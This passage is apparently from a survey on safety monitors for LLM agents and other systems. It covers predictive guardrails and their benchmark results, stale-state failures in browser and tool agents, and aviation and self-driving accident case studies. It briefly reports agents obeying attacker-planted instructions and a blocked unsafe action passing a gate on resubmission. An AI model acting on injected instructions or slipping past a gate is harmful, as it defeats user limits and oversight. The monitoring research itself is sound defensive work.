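A guard can predict without a language model if it describes the agent's situation with a few true-or-false facts. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025), whose system was earlier called Pro2Guard, gives the example of a household agent that must not leave a lit stove unattended for too long. The model uses three facts: whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed.

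They record the agent doing each task 30 times and count how often it moves from one combination of facts to another. In the stove example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times. The stove was on in the next state 31 of those times, so the model gives that change a probability of about 17%. Software uses these probabilities to calculate the chance that the agent will never reach the unsafe combination, and the guard intervenes when this chance falls below a threshold.

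Because the model is small, the software can calculate the answer for every combination in advance. Looking up an answer adds 5 to 28 milliseconds per decision for models with up to 16 states.

Wang and Wei tested two interventions on a GPT-4o-mini agent. One stops the task, while the other adds a warning to the agent's prompt and lets it continue.

| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed runs |
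|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

At the 0.9 threshold, stopping the agent reduced unsafe runs by 94% and completed runs by 82%. At 0.5, the reductions were 47% and 31%. A guard that stopped runs at random would reduce both by the same proportion, so the predictions carry information, but much of the safety gain came simply from stopping the agent. Warning the agent gave a much better trade-off, reducing unsafe runs by 65% and completed runs by only 20%.

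In a driving simulator, the same method warned up to 38.66 seconds in advance, but only at a threshold of 0.7, where it also raised an alarm in every safe run. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms, but in one collision scenario it warned only 0.34 seconds before impact.

A model with so few facts doesn't record how the agent reached its present state. Wang and Wei warn that a coarse set of facts can omit delayed effects and that their statistical guarantee doesn't cover this error. The guarantee also requires at least 530 recordings per household task, far more than the 30 they used.

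### A guard built for speed

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a fixed-size summary of earlier steps, so it doesn't have to process the whole history each time. A language model with fixed parameters converts each observation and action into a list of numbers, which a small neural network uses to update the summary. The network then predicts the summary that would follow the proposed action and uses that prediction to calculate two scores, one for immediate danger and one for accumulated risk.

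The second score is for cases where every step looks routine. In one example, an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later exposes it by creating a public link.

DreamGuard takes 25 milliseconds per check on average. SafePred took between 7 and 19 seconds when Lin and colleagues ran it on the same four benchmarks. On SafetyDrift, the benchmark that supplied its training data, DreamGuard caught 96% of unsafe runs and raised false alarms in 4% of safe ones. On AgentDojo, which it had not trained on, it caught 77% and raised false alarms in 29%. An alarm threshold set on one kind of task evidently doesn't transfer well to another.

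Lin and colleagues also tested guards on a GPT-5.1 agent that called simulated tools in 48 unsafe and 52 harmless cases.

| Guard | Unsafe cases handled safely | Harmless cases completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 48 | 49 of 52 |
| SafePred | 20 of 48 | 35 of 52 |
| TS-Guard (checks the proposed action) | 32 of 48 | 47 of 52 |
| DreamGuard | 35 of 48 | 47 of 52 |

SafePred did far worse here than in its developers' tests, which is a reason for caution about the original results. But a team presenting a rival system has little incentive to make SafePred perform as well as it can, and Chen and colleagues designed it for agents that work through a screen. DreamGuard beat TS-Guard, which has no predictive model, by only three cases.

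### The Harbin tests

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) is the most thorough study of predictive guardrails so far. Zhao, Liu and colleagues at the Harbin Institute of Technology, who developed none of these systems, examined whether predictions improve safety, whether they are accurate, and whether agents act on their content.

The researchers compared three arrangements. In the first, the agent acted without predictions. In the second, it could consult a predictor but was free to ignore its predictions. In the third, a gate modelled on SafePred checked proposed actions and sent back those it rated too risky. The same language model served as both agent and predictor in the main tests.

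The digital tasks came from HarnessAudit, which limits the tools, files and information an agent may use. Its safety score falls with each violation, and its completion score gives partial credit. The household tasks came from IS-Bench, a simulation in which "confirmed safe success" means the agent finished the task and passed the safety checks. Each cell below gives the result without predictions, then with the gate.

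| Agent | Digital safety score | Digital completion score | Household confirmed safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 to 85.1 | 83.6 to 82.4 | 23.0% to 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 to 72.2 | 88.1 to 88.2 | 20.4% to 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 to 74.5 | 85.7 to 77.3 | 28.3% to 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 to 78.3 | 89.8 to 85.2 | 27.5% to 26.0% |

The gate raised the safety score for all four agents on digital tasks. Gemini's gain of 2.7 points may be partly due to chance, because the Qwen agent's score without predictions varied by 2 points across three sets of runs. The other three gains are much larger than that variation.

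On household tasks, confirmed safe success rose for one agent, Gemini, and fell for three. The fall for Qwen was about one task, and the fall for GPT-5.6-Terra was also small. Gemini's percentages match 32 successes in 157 tasks without the gate and 31 in 94 with it, so its improvement may partly reflect which tasks the team was able to score. Overall, the gate seems to have had no consistent effect in the household simulation.

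The gate multiplied average token use per task by 6.3 on digital tasks and by 3.2 on household tasks, because the predictor needs the history and the rules at every check, and each rejected action requires another proposal and another check.

Optional advice achieved less. On digital tasks, it lowered the safety score for Qwen and GLM and raised it slightly for Gemini and GPT-5.6-Terra. Agents consulted the predictor in 25% to 47% of digital tasks and at most 16% of household tasks. On digital tasks, they changed their proposed action after about nine in ten consultations, but the recorded rate of turning unsafe actions into safe ones was 0% to 20%. The rate was 0% for GPT-5.6-Terra, so its 2.6-point gain in safety score probably came from something other than corrected actions.

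### How a blocked action got through

A gate can fail even after detecting the danger. In one household run, the agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the action, and the predictor generated advice to switch off the strip first. The agent tried but could not, because the strip has no switch in this simulation.

The agent then proposed pouring again. The predictor's output still mentioned the live strip, but this time it gave the action a risk score of 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, so the gate allowed it. The agent poured the water and failed both the safety check and the task.

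The gate failed because the predictor's model of the room was wrong about what the agent could do, and because the gate assessed the same dangerous action afresh when the agent resubmitted it. Wan and colleagues' calculation applies directly here, since it covers planners that retry until a monitor approves. A gate that kept its earlier verdict until the danger had gone would have stopped this run.

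### Missed risks behind high accuracy

Zhao and colleagues tested the predictions separately from the agents. They gave seven models the first part of a recorded run and asked whether a particular action would be risky. The action was the next one or a later one, up to six steps ahead on digital tasks and three on household tasks.

The models often had good overall accuracy but missed many of the risky actions. As with the images of wax, accuracy can stay high despite such misses when most cases are safe.

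Several models caught far fewer risks beyond the first step, even where their accuracy hardly changed. But Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to simulate agents' surroundings, remained fairly steady when it judged the later action directly, and some models recovered at later steps on household tasks. Predicting each intermediate step didn't reliably help. When Qwen3.5-27B had the full rules and looked six steps ahead, predicting each step made it more accurate overall but worse at catching risks.

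The test is somewhat harder than a guard's real job. To judge an action five steps away, a model must first guess what the agent will do in between, whereas a working guard checks again at every step. Weak long-range prediction therefore matters most for actions like the Python upgrade, where the next check comes too late, and those are also the cases that justify using a predictive guard.

### Altered and inverted predictions

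If a gate improves safety because agents learn something from its predictions, then damaging the predictions should remove the benefit. Zhao and colleagues tried this in several ways on the digital tasks. These are the results for Qwen3.5-27B:

| What the gate used | Safety score | Completion score |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal predictions | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Normal verdicts, with unrelated text instead of the explanation and advice | 88.6 | 71.9 |
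| Inverted predictions | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of trying the action in a sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

With inverted predictions, the gate blocked actions that the predictor had rated safe and allowed those it had rated risky. The agent completed almost nothing, but its safety score was the highest of all, because an agent that can't take ordinary steps seldom gets far enough to break a rule. Under the same treatment, GLM scored 87.4 for safety and 19.8 for completion, and Gemini scored 100 and 4.7.

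A higher safety score can therefore come from blocking work, but this doesn't explain every gain in the main test. Normal predictions raised Qwen's safety score by 8.3 points and lowered its completion score by only 1.2, so the gate must have been fairly selective. GLM's 10.1-point gain is more doubtful because its completion score fell by 8.4.

The result with unrelated text does not fully support Zhao and colleagues' interpretation that safety gains don't depend on valid predictions. They replaced the explanation and removed the risk score, the rules and the suggested actions, but they kept the predictor's verdict on whether the action was risky, so the gate still had useful information. The test does show that Qwen needed the explanation and advice to find another way to finish the task. Gemini needed them for safety as well, since both of its scores fell when the explanation was missing,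 irrelevant or garbled.

Agents can also treat a favourable prediction as permission. In one recorded run, an agent prepared a compliance report and checked it with the predictor. The predictor predicted no violations, so the agent filed the report unchanged. The benchmark's evaluator then recorded a breach of a rule about access to neighbouring cases.

### Trying an action in a sandbox

A sandbox replaces prediction with observation. The software copies the current state, carries out the proposed action in the copy and checks the result against the safety rules. If prediction errors were the main problem, this should help a good deal.

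The sandbox helped one of the three agents, Gemini, whose safety score was 82.4 with the sandbox and 72.2 with predictions. Gemini's completion score also rose slightly. For Qwen and GLM, the safety scores with the sandbox were within a point of those with predictions. All three agents still broke rules later in their runs.

A sandbox tests one action from one state, using whatever safety checks are available. Moving an internal file to a workspace folder causes no violation in the copy, even though it is a step toward the later leak. The copy also goes out of date if the real page or file changes before the agent acts. For a short task with a reliable copy, a sandbox still seems better than a prediction, because it removes one source of error without clearly making any of the three agents less safe.

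### Why the results differ

The gains that Chen and colleagues report are much larger than those in the Harbin tests, but the two teams measured different things. On WASP, the GPT-4o agent broke the rules in nearly half the tasks because it obeyed instructions planted by an attacker. A general safety prompt alone raised compliance from 55% to 77%. The digital tasks in the Harbin tests concern subtler limits on access and information, and their scores reflect the number and severity of violations instead of pass or fail.

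The effect on task completion probably depends on the agent. SafePred also detects when an agent is repeating a useless step and suggests a new plan. This is valuable for an agent like the GPT-4o one tested on OS-Harm, which finished 22% of its tasks. The agents in the Harbin tests already had completion scores above 83 on digital tasks, so better planning had less room to improve them.

Chen and colleagues also used separate models for the agent and the predictor, while the main Harbin tests used the same model for both, which makes shared errors more likely. Zhao and colleagues checked whether this mattered by giving the Qwen agent predictions from Gemini-3.7-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Safety improved by 2.7 and 3.7 points, less than the 8.3 points with Qwen's own predictions. Sharing a model therefore did not limit the gate's safety gains, at least for this agent.

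The response to an alarm matters at least as much as the guard's prediction method. SeerGuard ends the task when it raises an alarm, which loses a lot of harmless work. With ProbGuard, the agent completed nearly five times as many runs when the guard warned it as when the guard stopped the task at the same threshold, but more runs were unsafe.

Every team found that a gate improved safety on digital tasks, which is fairly good evidence for using one. The evidence that looking ahead causes the improvement is weaker, because the closest comparisons with guards that check only the present action differ by a few tasks. A convincing test would run the same guard with and without its forecast of later consequences, on a large set of tasks in which the harm comes late. SafePred reports such a comparison on its 44 long-term tasks, where removing the long-term forecast changed the outcome in three.

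## Software agents acting on a page or file that has changed

A guard can correctly predict an action's consequences and still approve a harmful action, because the page or file may change while the guard is working. An agent takes a screenshot or reads a file, spends several seconds choosing an action, and then acts on whatever is there by then. Like the robot arm with its stored map, the agent relies on the frozen-world assumption. A slow guard such as SafePred increases the risk by giving the page more time to change.

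Operating-system programmers call this problem "time of check to time of use". In the classic case, a program checks that it may open the file with a certain name, then opens whatever file has that name. If another program has given that name to a different file in between, the first program opens a file it never checked. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two standard remedies. The program can keep a direct reference to the file instead of looking up its name again, or the operating system can check and open the file in a single step. Browsers have no general way to combine an agent's check and its click into a single step.

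A stale check was correct when it was made but no longer holds when the agent acts. Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, cite an average gap of 6.51 seconds between looking and acting on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks. In their own runs with an ordinary agent, the screen changed noticeably during the gap in 17.4% of steps. The spot the agent was about to click changed in only 1.2% of cases, so most changes were elsewhere on the screen.

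### Ten browser agents

Jiang and colleagues at Ohio State University tested ten open-source browser agents. The tests used five real websites and nine pages that the team built to change on a fixed schedule while the agent is reasoning.

| What changes | Built pages | Real websites | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | A subscription box covers a button; an advert moves | Rotating promotions on eBay and Amazon | 7 of 10 |
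| Data | A ticket price rises; an item sells out | Share and Bitcoin prices; a shared spreadsheet | 10 of 10 |
| Expiring items | A one-time login code or a CAPTCHA times out | None | 10 of 10 |

Seven agents failed in all 14 cases. The other three (Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use) resisted all five layout changes but failed in the remaining nine cases.

These three agents click a particular page element, such as a link, instead of a point on the screen. If the link moves, the click still reaches it, and if the link disappears, the click usually just fails. Midscene, another agent, also reads the page's structure, but it clicks by screen position and failed in every layout case. Targeting elements directly doesn't help when the button stays in place but the price beside it changes.

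The results don't show how often agents make these mistakes in ordinary use, because the built pages are designed to change at the worst moment. Some of the real-website cases are also strict. For example, an agent fails if it reports a share price that has since moved, which could easily happen to a person reading the price aloud. Still, no agent passed any case involving changed data or an expired code, which is striking.

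### A ticket that rises to $700

In one of the constructed cases, the user tells the agent to buy a plane ticket if it costs $600 or less. Suppose the page shows $500 when the agent looks, and it takes ten seconds to decide to buy. After four seconds, the price rises to $700. The agent still clicks the button, which hasn't moved. The next page doesn't show the new price, so the agent has no further chance to notice the change, and it spends $100 more than the user allowed.

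The agent reasoned correctly from what it had read. A guard that checked the click against the same screenshot would also have approved it, however well it predicted consequences, because $500 is within the limit. Lowering the limit to $550 as a safety margin wouldn't have prevented the purchase either.

A better remedy is to send the condition along with the purchase, as an investor does with an order to buy shares at no more than a stated price. The seller's computer then compares the prices and completes the sale in one step. Jiang and colleagues propose that browsers similarly let an agent attach a precondition to an action, and carry out the action only if the precondition still holds.

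### Files that an agent read earlier

An agent can act on outdated text long after a file changes, because it keeps what it has read and may rely on it many steps later. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) gives the example of an agent that maintains an online shop. The agent reads that orders of $100 or more qualify for free shipping. Someone then lowers the threshold to $50 in the file. When a user asks about a $60 order, the agent answers that it doesn't qualify.

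They tested this with 40 questions whose answers were in a set of files. Each agent first read a file containing a false fact, and the test software then restored the true version. The table shows how many questions each model answered correctly. When the files were correct throughout, every model answered all 40 correctly.

| Model | No help | Alert that the file changed | Must view the change before answering | Old text replaced or removed |
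|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 26 | 36 | 40 |
| GLM 5.2 | 15 | 23 | 31 | 40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 | 31 | 38 | 40 |

An alert helped mainly when the agent reread the file. GLM answered correctly in 17 of the 18 tasks in which it reread the file after an alert, but in only 6 of the other 22. Making the agent view each change worked better but used about 70% more tokens with GLM than replacing the old text.

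The results in the last column are impressive, but Liu and colleagues' prototype detects only edits made through one editing tool. If a person edits the file in another program, the agent keeps the old text. The prototype also doesn't correct plans or summaries that the agent has already based on the old text.

### Gaps between one tool call and the next

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for the same weakness in agents that use email, calendars, banking and chat through software tools. For example, an agent might check that an hour is free in a calendar and then book a meeting in a separate call. They collected 66 tasks that need at least two calls, and judged by hand that 56 could go wrong if something changed between calls.

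They tried three defences with a GPT-4o agent:

- Rewriting the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. This reduced the number of risky plans from 55 to 53.
- Detecting risky pairs of calls automatically from the tools' descriptions. This caught at most 25% of the risky sequences, and only 14% of those that the agent itself planned.
- Fusing a risky pair into a single tool. In the chat environment, this cut the average gap between the two calls from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

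All three together lowered the share of vulnerable runs from 12% to 8%, or from about eight runs to about five, which is weak evidence of an improvement. The 12% is hard to reconcile with the hand labels, which mark 55 of 66 plans as risky. Both percentages count runs in which a change could have caused harm, whether or not anything changed.

Fusing calls seems the most useful of the three because it removes the model's thinking time from the gap between the two calls. But it suits only cases where ordinary code can decide what to do with the first result. For example, code can book an hour if it is free, but choosing which of six meetings to move requires the model.

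### Checking again just before acting

An agent that has to think between looking at a page or file and acting on it can check it again before acting. Jiang and colleagues built such a check for web pages. While the agent reasons, the browser records elements that appear, disappear or change size, and text that changes. Just before the action, a program reads this record and, if it contains any changes, cancels the action and alerts the user.

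They added the recheck to OpenAI's sample agent and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. The agent acted on outdated information at least once in every case without the recheck, and never with it. A written warning to watch for page changes had no measurable effect. The recheck added less than 0.05 seconds to each step.

About 0.13 seconds pass between the recheck and the action. If a page changes once, at a random moment in the ten seconds between looking and acting, the chance that it changes after the recheck is about 1.3%.

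The perfect score is based on stale actions rather than completed tasks, so an agent can cancel entering an expired login code and score perfectly even though it still hasn't logged in. The recheck also cancels actions after harmless changes, such as a new advert loading. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge these needless interruptions but don't report how common they are.

Su and colleagues' results suggest that rechecking the screen can make an agent much less likely to succeed. They tested PUSV, an existing recheck that compares the pixels on the screen before each click. On 49 web tasks with changing pages, it lowered one agent's success rate from 39.5% to 33.3% and another's from 34.7% to 32.0%. On live dashboards, the first agent's rate fell from 70% to 52%. The recheck made little difference to success on 100 desktop tasks, where the screen mostly stays the same until the agent acts.

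The researchers' own system, NightWatch, uses a small model to judge whether a change matters. Before a click, the model checks, for example, whether the target is still there and whether a new window covers it. NightWatch raised the first agent's success rate on the web tasks to 44.2% but left the second agent's at 34.7%. Average scores varied by four or five points from run to run, so it isn't clear that NightWatch is better than no recheck, though it does seem better than comparing pixels.

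NightWatch would probably miss the ticket's price rise, though, unless the price is right beside the button. Before a click, it checks the area around the target and any new windows. The recheck by Jiang and colleagues would detect the new price, but it would also stop for the advert. A recheck that reread only the price and compared it with $600 would avoid both mistakes. Liu and colleagues' system does something similar for files by ignoring edits outside the lines that the agent read. To do this on a web page, someone first has to work out which facts the decision depended on.

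### After a failed recheck

After cancelling an action, the agent can reason again from the start or correct only the detail that changed. Chen and Wang (2026) compared these options on small test pages in *One Step, Four Clocks*. In some tasks, the agent had to click a balloon, and in another it had to type a login code. The table shows successes out of 100.

| Change while the agent was reasoning | Act as planned | Reason again | Update only the position or code |
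|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon drifts at 1 pixel/s | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Balloon drifts at 2 pixels/s | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon drifts at 4 pixels/s | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumps once, then stays still | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Page replaces the code once | 0 | 98 | 100 |

Reasoning again works when the page changes once and then stays still. If the page keeps changing, the second decision is also out of date, because it can take another six seconds. At 2 pixels per second, the original click would have hit the balloon, but reasoning again made the agent miss.

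Updating one detail took about a thousandth of a second, but Chen and Wang had to write a separate update method for each kind of task. Updating a detail also can't help when the action itself has become wrong. For the $700 ticket, the agent needs to decide again, and the right decision is not to buy.

### Saved plans for infrastructure

Engineers who manage servers have a similar problem, but the gap between check and action can last for days. Many use Terraform, a HashiCorp tool that sets up servers, databases and networks from configuration files. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, Terraform's preview reads the current state of what exists, compares it with the configuration and lists the changes needed. An engineer can save this list as a plan, review it and apply it later. Terraform then carries out the listed actions without asking for confirmation.

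Terraform uses version numbers to detect stale plans. It keeps a record of the infrastructure, called the state, and gives each new version a higher serial number. An answer on HashiCorp's forum, *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, explains that a saved plan contains the serial number it was based on and an identifier for the record's history. If either differs from the latest record, Terraform will not apply the plan. HashiCorp's hosted service discards a saved plan if another change goes through first, according to HashiCorp's *modes and options*.

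This test can raise false alarms. Another forum answer, *Showing what has changed on stale plan*, points out that a plan can become stale without any meaningful change, for instance when someone adds an existing server to the record. The engineer then has to make a new plan, which usually takes little effort.

The test can also miss real changes. If someone alters a server by hand through the cloud provider's website, Terraform's record stays the same and the serial numbers still match. According to KodeKloud's training notes, Terraform doesn't refresh that record against the real infrastructure before applying a saved plan, so the attempt may fail.

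*Nexus* (2026) found the same weakness in a version check for browser agents. In two trials, the agent acted on a snapshot after a newer one had replaced it, and the check rejected both actions. In two others, the page had changed but nobody had taken a new snapshot, and the check allowed both outdated actions. Two trials per condition is very few, but the result follows from the design, because the check compares records with each other without checking them against the page itself.

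For runs that apply changes without human approval, HashiCorp recommends ensuring that nobody can change the infrastructure outside Terraform. This brings the frozen-world assumption closer to true and leaves fewer changes for the check to detect. An agent can't prevent changes to someone else's website, but a company can often lock its own files and records while an agent works on them.

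## Service records and accident investigations

Some monitors with simplified models have been in service for years, and have both saved lives and missed fatal crashes. An accident investigation can show that a class of failure happens in ordinary use, and often exactly how it happens, but not how common it is, because investigators start from a crash and rarely examine the journeys on which the same weakness did no harm.

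### A fighter jet that pulls itself up

The clearest success is the F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged jet into the ground because they are disoriented, concentrating on a target or unconscious from a tight turn. In *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the US Air Force Research Laboratory credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the manufacturer's count as 12 saves and 13 pilots.

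The system compares the jet's position with a stored map of the terrain. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it rolls the jet upright and pulls up when it calculates that a crash is imminent. This is a form of runtime assurance in which the pilot is the main controller and the automatic pull-up is the backup. The check therefore only has to establish whether one short manoeuvre would still clear the ground, so it needs only a simple model of that manoeuvre.

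Suppose a jet is diving at 250 m/s. It takes one second to roll upright, then pulls up along a circular arc with an acceleration of 4 *g* towards the centre. In a 30° dive, it loses 125 m during the roll and 213 m during the pull-up, so the recovery has to start at least 338 m (about 1,100 ft) above flat ground. In a 60° dive, the recovery has to start at about 1,013 m (3,300 ft). A fixed warning height would be too low for the steep dive or would cause false alarms in the shallow one.

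Activation heights in real flights also vary. Popular Science reports two flights in which the pilot lost consciousness. The system took control at about 2,600 ft above the ground in one and about 4,000 ft in the other. Both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped complete the recovery.

Auto GCAS intervenes only when a jet must pull up immediately to avoid hitting the ground. A monitor that projected the jet's current path would predict a crash in every diving attack, because the pilot deliberately points the jet at the ground. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that in the system's first save, it pulled a jet out of a steep strafing attack a split second before impact. Waiting this long should keep false alarms rare, but it leaves little room for error in the map or in the model of the pull-up.

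The frozen-world assumption suits ground avoidance unusually well because terrain doesn't move. A stored map can still omit a mast built after the map was made, and it doesn't include other aircraft. When the count of saves was 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, AFRL described a combined system for avoiding both the ground and other aircraft as still "near transition".

Flying into terrain accounts for 75% of F-16 deaths but only 26% of lost aircraft, according to Air Force estimates. So even a perfect ground monitor would not prevent about three-quarters of aircraft losses. AFRL says Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of the deaths from flying into terrain. The recorded saves can't confirm that figure because they exclude crashes the system failed to prevent. They are still strong evidence that the system works, especially the saves of unconscious pilots, who could hardly have recovered in time by themselves.

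### Aircraft that are about to level off

Other aircraft are harder to model than hills because they change course. TCAS, the collision system on large airliners, gives two levels of warning: a traffic alert, which tells the pilots that another aircraft may be a threat, and an avoidance command, which tells them to climb, descend or level off. Airlines train pilots to obey a command immediately but not to manoeuvre on a traffic alert alone (Wagner, 2026, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*).

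TCAS often gives commands that pilots and air traffic controllers consider unnecessary. One cause is an aircraft climbing or descending quickly before levelling off 1,000 ft from another, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

Suppose an airliner is flying level at 11,000 ft while another aircraft climbs beneath it at 3,000 ft/min (50 ft/s), and the second pilot intends to level off at 10,000 ft. When the climbing aircraft reaches 9,750 ft, it is 1,250 ft below the airliner, and a straight-line projection puts it at the airliner's height in 25 seconds. If the two are also converging horizontally, TCAS may command the airliner to move, even though the other aircraft will level off after another 250 ft.

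The projection is accurate about the aircraft's present movement but leaves out the pilot's intention. If the pilot slowed the last part of the climb to 1,000 ft/min, the projected time would rise from 25 to 75 seconds, and the monitor would be much less likely to raise an alarm. Improvements to TCAS have reduced these false alarms but not eliminated them. TCAS also often issues commands when pilots are keeping their aircraft apart by sight, because its rules don't account for the smaller gaps that are normal then.

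A better model can reduce both kinds of error. The NTSB cites FAA simulation studies in which ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for airliners, improved safety by 20% and gave 65% fewer alerts than TCAS. Developers completed the standard in 2018, but no airline was using the system when the NTSB published its report in January 2026.

TCAS gives no avoidance commands below 900 ft above the ground when an aircraft is descending, or below 1,100 ft when it is climbing. When engineers chose these heights, TCAS could not reliably distinguish an aircraft waiting beside the runway from one in the air, so waiting aircraft triggered commands in the cockpits of arriving ones. Newer transponders, the radio devices that identify aircraft, also transmit whether the aircraft is on the ground. This gives TCAS the variable it lacked, but nobody lowered the cut-off heights.

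### The Washington collision

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington. All 67 people aboard died. The jet was about to land when they collided at 278 ft above sea level, far below the height at which TCAS stops giving commands.

The jet's TCAS gave a traffic alert about 20 seconds before impact. The alert, "Traffic, traffic", didn't indicate where to look. To find the helicopter, the pilots first had to look down at a display, whose symbols don't show which way other aircraft are heading. The FAA estimates in its guidance that a pilot needs 12.5 seconds to identify an approaching aircraft, recognise the danger and manoeuvre clear of it. That left the pilots about 7.5 seconds to start looking, during a demanding turn towards the runway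 at night.

The pilots saw the helicopter about one second before impact. Two aircraft on a steady collision course hardly move across each other's windscreens, and people notice moving objects more easily than still ones. City lights behind the helicopter made it harder to see. TCAS had worked as designed, but the NTSB concluded that its cut-off heights and alert criteria made it ineffective in this encounter.

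The control tower's own monitor also detected the conflict. It uses three methods to find aircraft that are close or converging, but gives the controller the same alert whichever method triggers it. The alert had been active for about six seconds when the controller asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the jet. The controller then told them to pass behind it, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked that part of the message.

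The NTSB cites estimates that 81–87% of these tower alerts are nuisance alerts. In one study of 607 alerts, controllers took no action after 44% of those near airports. When they did act, they had usually done so before the alert sounded. Given this record, a controller can have little reason to treat even a correct alert as more urgent than the last one.

The helicopter's pilots also had tablets with a traffic app. In the NTSB's reconstruction, the app could have shown a warning 48 seconds before the collision. But Army pilots said they didn't watch the tablets while flying low over the city, and the crew's helmets could not receive the spoken warning. An earlier prediction would not have helped this crew without a way to deliver it.

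### Would ACAS X have prevented it?

With ACAS Xa, the jet's crew would have received the traffic alert about 8 seconds earlier but still no avoidance command, because the newer system has the same cut-off heights. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated the encounter with lower cut-offs, and with ACAS Xr, a helicopter version still in development. They ran each condition at least 100 times with different sensor errors.

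| Change | Reduction in the risk of a near collision |
|---|---|
| TCAS on the jet, with commands down to 300 ft | More than 65% |
| ACAS Xa on the jet, with commands down to 300 ft | More than 90% |
| ACAS Xr on the helicopter, with no change to the jet's cut-off | More than 50% |

The first row suggests that the cut-off mattered more than the age of the jet's system. Once the system could give commands, a better model reduced the remaining risk from as much as 35% of the original to less than 10%. Jeannin and colleagues' verification of ACAS X would not have revealed this weakness, because it left out the system's adjustments near the ground.

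The simulations assume that pilots obey a command within five seconds. They count near collisions rather than actual ones because the simulated aircraft have no size. More importantly, they cover only variations of one encounter that ended in a crash, so they don't show how many unnecessary commands the lower cut-off would cause on ordinary landings. The NTSB recommends that the FAA evaluate whether lower cut-offs are feasible before requiring them. This seems right, because an unnecessary command at 300 ft would interrupt a landing when the crew has little time to deal with it.

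The helicopter route also made good alerts difficult. A helicopter following the route along the river's east bank at its maximum height of 200 ft would pass about 75 ft below a jet landing on that runway. That is within the 100 ft vertical limit for a near collision, so two crews could follow their published paths exactly and still trigger an alert. Adjusting the monitor could not separate normal traffic from dangerous traffic here, because some of the normal traffic was dangerous.

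The NTSB's statement of probable cause begins with this route. It blames the FAA for placing the route so close to the runway's approach path, for failing to review it, and for failing to act on warnings about the risk of a collision. It also blames the air traffic system's heavy reliance on pilots to see and avoid one another. The other causes are:

- the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet, which they had said they could see;
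- the tower team's high workload, which led to inadequate warnings;
- the army's failure to make pilots aware of altimeter errors, which led the crew to fly above the route's maximum height.

The limitations of the collision-avoidance systems appear only among the contributing factors. TCAS was a last defence that failed after several others had. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) quotes the board's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, as saying that the conditions for the accident "were in place long before the night of Jan. 29".

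### A pedestrian with no history

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The car was driving itself, with a human operator on board to take over if necessary. The NTSB's 2019 report found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The car was then travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h) and was about 110 m away, more than three times the distance it needed to stop.

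The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and switched between the two several times before classifying her as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it sometimes predicted that she would stay where she was and sometimes that she would travel along the neighbouring lane. Until 1.2 seconds before impact, it did not predict that she would cross fully into the car's lane.

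By then the car was about 23 m away and needed 31 m to stop with braking at 6 m/s². A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact would have left enough room to stop, because the car was still about 49 m away and needed 32 m.

As the software represented it, this failure belongs to the class in which others change course, but Herzberg was walking across the road and didn't suddenly turn. The crash is poor evidence against simple motion models, because a constant-velocity forecast that kept her last two positions through each change of label would probably have predicted the danger earlier. The software discarded measurements it needed, much as the filter in the maze experiment by Mootz and colleagues discarded the position of the block.

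Two of Uber's decisions made the error harder to correct. To avoid braking for false alarms, the company had programmed a one-second pause between detecting an emergency and responding to it. This used up nearly all the remaining time, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h). Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own computer was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with the factory system on. It avoided a collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product, but the result supports the case for a second monitor that doesn't depend on the main system's classifications.

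The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. Uber relied on the operator to catch prediction errors like this one but did too little to make sure she could.

### A fallback that caused harm

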